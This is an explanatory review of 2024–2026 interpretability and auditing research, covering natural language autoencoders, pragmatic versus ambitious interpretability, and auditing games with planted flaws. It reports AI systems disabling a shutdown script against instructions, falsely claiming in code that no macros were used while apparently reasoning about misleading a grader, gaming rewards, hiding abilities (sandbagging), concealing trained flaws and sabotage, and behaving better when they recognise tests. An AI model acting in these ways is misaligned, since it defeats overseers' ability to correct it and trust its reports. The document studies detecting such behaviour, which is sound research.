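*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) observes that natural language autoencoders (NLAs) use English in place of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, so nobody has to label features afterwards. The reported NLAs explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that an outside group's NLA for a Qwen model explained 70%, compared with 75% for Anthropic's, which had five times the data.

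Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* acknowledges that nobody can directly check whether a description is accurate, so the method rewards reconstruction instead, which allows invented details into the descriptions. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a passage concerns Korean court records. The description "Korean historical records" gives a reconstruction error of 0.30. Another description adds the title of a famous chronicle that the passage never mentions, which lowers the error to 0.25 because the title evokes the right period and style. Training will favour the second description even though it is false. Both parts of the autoencoder first learn from summaries written by Claude. The descriptions keep the layout of those summaries, short paragraphs with bold topic headings, although the writing gets worse during training.

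Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an NLA named a Korean chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about a passage's theme were more often true than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Deleting true claims from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to establish whether a particular claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training in their models, but *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that unsupported details increased in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. The paper's alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit a description, which preserved the descriptions' usefulness and slowed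 the increase in unsupported details.

Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence of a good description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an independent version by Chalnev whose descriptions identified the correct activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did, so a description can identify an activation without conveying what it represents.

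Interventions give better support. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to refer to a mouse instead, converted the original and edited versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed about half the time. In another case, an early version of the model answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

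Claims about what a model believes are harder to check, because the text contains no answer to compare them with. A useful control would be to give the verbalizer random vectors, or activations from an untrained network, and see what it writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used random vectors as a control for steering, which is a different test. Lindsey inserted random vectors into Claude, and on the 9 trials in 100 where it detected anything, the words it named followed no discernible pattern. If a verbalizer describes random vectors as fluently and specifically as real activations, an auditor can't take fluency or detail as a sign that a description is true.

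## How have interpretability researchers responded?

Interpretability researchers found many of these faults themselves, and they mostly accept that an attribution graph or a written description of an activation needs further tests. They disagree about what the field should do next.

### Explanations as hypotheses

Anthropic's researchers generally hold that a method is useful if it suggests what to test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They asked the model to work out a sum with a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which might have looked like deliberate deception. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder (NLA) suggested instead that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and relied on that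 answer later. They referred to deception only at the token where the model misreported the tool's result. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to misreport it. An attribution graph also indicated that the model computed its answer early, but the graph is another post-hoc explanation, so this agreement is weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

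In a related experiment, a system prompt stated that even numbers earned a reward, and a user asked for an odd number. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description of one token and converted that edit into a change to the model's activations. Opus gave odd numbers much more often than it did after a random change. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by making the model more likely to output a word in the edit.

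However, researchers may not need the tools to come up with such hypotheses. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) took four behaviours whose causes NLAs had helped to find, described each behaviour without its cause, and asked two older Claude models to guess the cause. For every behaviour, each model included the reported cause in its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. For the misreported sum, it was the first guess in all 20 attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes and may have accidentally hinted at them. The four authors, three of whom also worked on the NLA paper, conclude that auditors mostly need help deciding which hypothesis is right.

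### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) before giving them a lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team says it has also stopped pursuing the near-complete reverse engineering of networks. It now picks a goal that matters for safety, finds a task on current models that measures progress towards it, and compares methods on that task. Under a rule the team calls "method minimalism", researchers start with prompting, probes, steering or reading the chain of thought, and try something more complicated only if those fail.

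The team thinks its SAE research went slowly because it lacked such a task. Reconstruction error fell, but nobody knew how low it had to be or what people could do with an SAE once the error was low enough.

A study of Gemini 2.5 Pro illustrates the new approach. The model was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal and had been warned that it would shut down if it asked for the next problem before finishing them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to state that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The chain of thought could have been misleading, but changing the prompt tested this explanation directly, without any need to examine the network's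 internals.

This approach accepts much of the critique. The team would count a probe that detects harmful requests as a success even if it explained nothing. The refused loan applicant would still not have been given a reason. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University defends the field partly on similar grounds, by listing improvements that came out of it. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find an image classifier that beat the existing ones. An explanation can lead to a better classifier without being faithful.

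Others worry that practical tests will crowd out understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects that if methods are judged by whether they beat simple baselines, researchers will keep any that do, whether or not they learned anything from them. A commenter on the DeepMind post adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their theories would be useful. The DeepMind team concedes that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do, and recommends stopping to check for progress after about two weeks. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works more freely, exploring a question with whatever methods seem promising and using an objective task mainly as a final check.

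### The case for full reverse engineering

Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of the field's programme is "probably dead", according to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who worked on the weight-sparse transformers, disagrees in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a statement of personal opinion. Gao argues that some questions, such as whether a model is scheming, are hard to settle from behaviour alone. Gao also argues that understanding why a safety method works would help people judge whether it will still work on future systems that differ from today's.

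Gao treats the present faults as problems of method, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does with its statistical controls. In one strict test, researchers would use a feature's description to predict its activations, substitute those predictions into the model, and check whether the model still performed well. A description that merely sounded right would fail. Gao writes that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so researchers have to start with weaker tests and gradually make them harder.

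As evidence of progress, Gao compares two circuits. The 2022 circuit for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels. In weight-sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain a behaviour of roughly similar complexity. But the researchers built those models to be readable, whereas GPT-2 was an ordinary network. Gao admits that this makes the comparison harder and expects the techniques to extend to existing models. Gao proposes an interpretable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018, as the next milestone.

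One commenter replied that no person could hold every detail of a large model in mind. Even a complete answer to a single question would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that might change the answer, and the backup pathways described earlier make this difficult in practice. If researchers settle for better-supported answers instead, their aim is close to the pragmatic one. The reply is a good argument against promising full understanding, and it resembles Rudin's point that a perfect explanation would be as complicated as the model. It isn't an argument against Gao's stricter tests, which would be useful to every camp.

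Another commenter defends the ambitious aim because simple signals tend to fail once developers optimise against them. Google accidentally penalised written reasoning, for example. A deeper understanding might let developers fix the cause of a problem instead of training against its symptoms, though nobody has shown this for a large model.

### The critics' position in 2026

The critics have changed their position too. In 2024, *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, co-written by Himabindu Lakkaraju, described a divide between people who believed that only models designed to be explained could be explained and those who believed that black boxes could be too. Two years later, Lakkaraju and Rudin both co-wrote a position paper with Moshkovitz and colleagues. They still prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but accept that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available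 for language models. They count SAEs, analyses of internal computations and chains of thought as post-hoc methods, although the label is awkward for a chain of thought because it comes before the answer.

Moshkovitz and colleagues object that researchers keep producing new methods without defining what an explanation should achieve or how anyone could show that it was wrong, though they don't ask researchers to stop developing methods. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Based on its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 11% gave any formal definition of the goal, while 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11% included a study with users. The team checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). With so small a sample, the true agreement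 rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 77% and 11% is too large to be a counting error.

They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 44.1% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 23.5% had either assumed faithfulness or not evaluated it. People chose methods more often because they were easy to use (52.9%) or popular (47.1%) than because rigorous research supported them (29.4%). Yet 76.5% said the methods had helped significantly or moderately. The sample is small, and people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to respond.

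The paper exempts research on model internals whose main goal is scientific understanding, which would include much of Gao's programme. It would not exempt an NLA used in a pre-release audit, because people use its descriptions to judge a model.

Some researchers reply that methods also came before theory in deep learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning had a clear measure of success, since anyone could see prediction improve, and that explainability has no comparable measure. Auditing games are an attempt to provide one.

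### Searching for planted flaws

In an auditing game, researchers train a flaw into a model and investigators try to identify it. The researchers know the answer, so they can count successes and compare tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the hidden objective in a game that Marks and others ran in 2025.

People can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes how the company gave the same model to AI agents instead. A single agent solved the game 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to solving it. The company also used this game to develop the agents, so they may succeed less often on other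 models.

Outside auditors usually can't search a model's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with an NLA could sometimes solve an adapted version of the game without this data, and did better than agents with other tools. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, puts the success rate of agents with the NLA at 12% to 15%, four to five times the baselines, so they still failed at least 85% of the time. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether human auditors could identify models that hid their abilities. The auditors classified only one of five models correctly at first and two of five later. Probes of the models' activations worked better than questioning the models, but gave false alarms.

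*AuditBench* tested 56 models instead of one, so its results depend less on any single flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 flaws each, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses at its flaw. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The table gives success rates for some of the tools. A "helper" is another language model that writes many varied prompts for the agent.

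| Tool added to ordinary questioning | Runs that found the flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The target continues raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| The target writes the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| The investigator starts the target's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

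The best tools therefore needed no access to the model's internals. Whether tools that used the internals helped at all depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On models that had learned their flaw from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, these tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% with questioning alone to 46.9%. With the same training against confession, they hardly changed the rate on models that had learned their flaw from example conversations. With the stronger training, they made the investigator slightly worse on both kinds of model.

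The training method also helped the best external tool. A model trained on documents about its flaw may produce similar passages when it continues raw text, and this tool reached 86.6% on one group of such models. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on questioning alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Some failures were the investigator agent's fault. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. The SAE tool picked out features about competitive programming, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. In another case, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with SAEs, compared with 1 without them. It found the bias in 15 runs when the model's reply was started with a helper's prompts.

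Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested more directly how training affects what interpretability tools find. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models with about a billion parameters. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles and three other techniques still gave very different results depending on the training method. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers built them into one of the model's original training stages instead of adding them afterwards, and harder still when a model learned them from another model's output. SAEs gave too little valid signal to include in the main results. Real flaws may arise in ways more like the harder cases, so success with a planted flaw is weak evidence that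 a tool will find one nobody planted.

### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues therefore looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary models. In one example, Gemma-3-27B was given code in which the function randomNum(max, min) picks a whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min. For randomNum(10, 2), the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. After an agent renamed the inputs to a and b, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names evidently caused most of the mistakes.

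The team turned the results of thousands of such experiments into a test. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour substantially. It did this with and without help from activation oracles, NLAs or SAEs. None of the tools improved its predictions. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the tools changed Opus's ranking score (where guessing gets 0.5) by between −0.012 and +0.004 across settings, and every difference was consistent with zero. The tools also didn't help other companies' models, or Opus after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

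Planted flaws may be easier to detect because they put something out of place in the activations, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually already in the prompt. The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but the NLA's outputs explicitly connected the two for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit had changed the behaviour.

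The test favours behaviours that someone can explain by editing the prompt, and nobody needs an interpretability tool for those. It also didn't allow the tools to change anything in the model, so its results don't cover steering or patching, and it didn't include attribution graphs. But if tools that read activations can't help with questions whose answers can be checked, there is less reason to trust them when no check is possible.

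These experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and the models became about as accurate as Opus 4.8. In a separate comparison, a model trained on another model's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the other model itself did, so there was no evidence of privileged access. Training the Qwen models to write explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak observers predict behaviour but misled stronger ones with confident, specific claims that were often false.

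### Use in assessments before release

Anthropic has described several uses of these methods on models it was about to release. For Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it used an agent that held hundreds of probing conversations at once, and its published assessment included some of the behaviours the agent found. The agent relied on conversation rather than on the model's internals.

Internal methods had a larger role with Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction in the activations associated with this recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%, so the original 0% was not good evidence of safety. The released model's actual rate could differ from 8%, because the edit only partly removed this recognition and may have had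 other effects. Nanda (2025) cites the case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as support for the pragmatic approach, because simple steering worked better than more complicated methods, including SAEs.

In 2026, Anthropic used NLAs in its audits of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. During training, Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had used none. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about how to mislead a grader, though it never wrote this. Anyone who read the code could see the false line, but the evidence that the model was thinking about a grader came from the NLA's descriptions.

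Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to estimate how often Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without mentioning it in its output. They sampled 50 tokens from each conversation and flagged the conversation if the description of any of them referred to an evaluation. Dubach reports that this flagged 26% of conversations from SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, and under 1% of ordinary conversations with Claude. The rate also changed as expected when the researchers made the tests more realistic. But the description "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as awareness, and a model could represent a text's format in this way without acting any differently because of it.

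NLAs invent details, so the researchers rely only to a limited extent on any single description and check their conclusions by other means. Karvonen and colleagues observe that the published assessments of Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 used interpretability on questions with no known answer, such as whether a model was reasoning silently about its grader. They also note that most of the examples came with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

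Anthropic has also tested its whole auditing procedure. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated agent audit five models together. They identified all three models that had learned to sabotage the company and did not flag the two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage, and in *AuditBench* the models trained most strongly to conceal their behavior were the hardest to audit.
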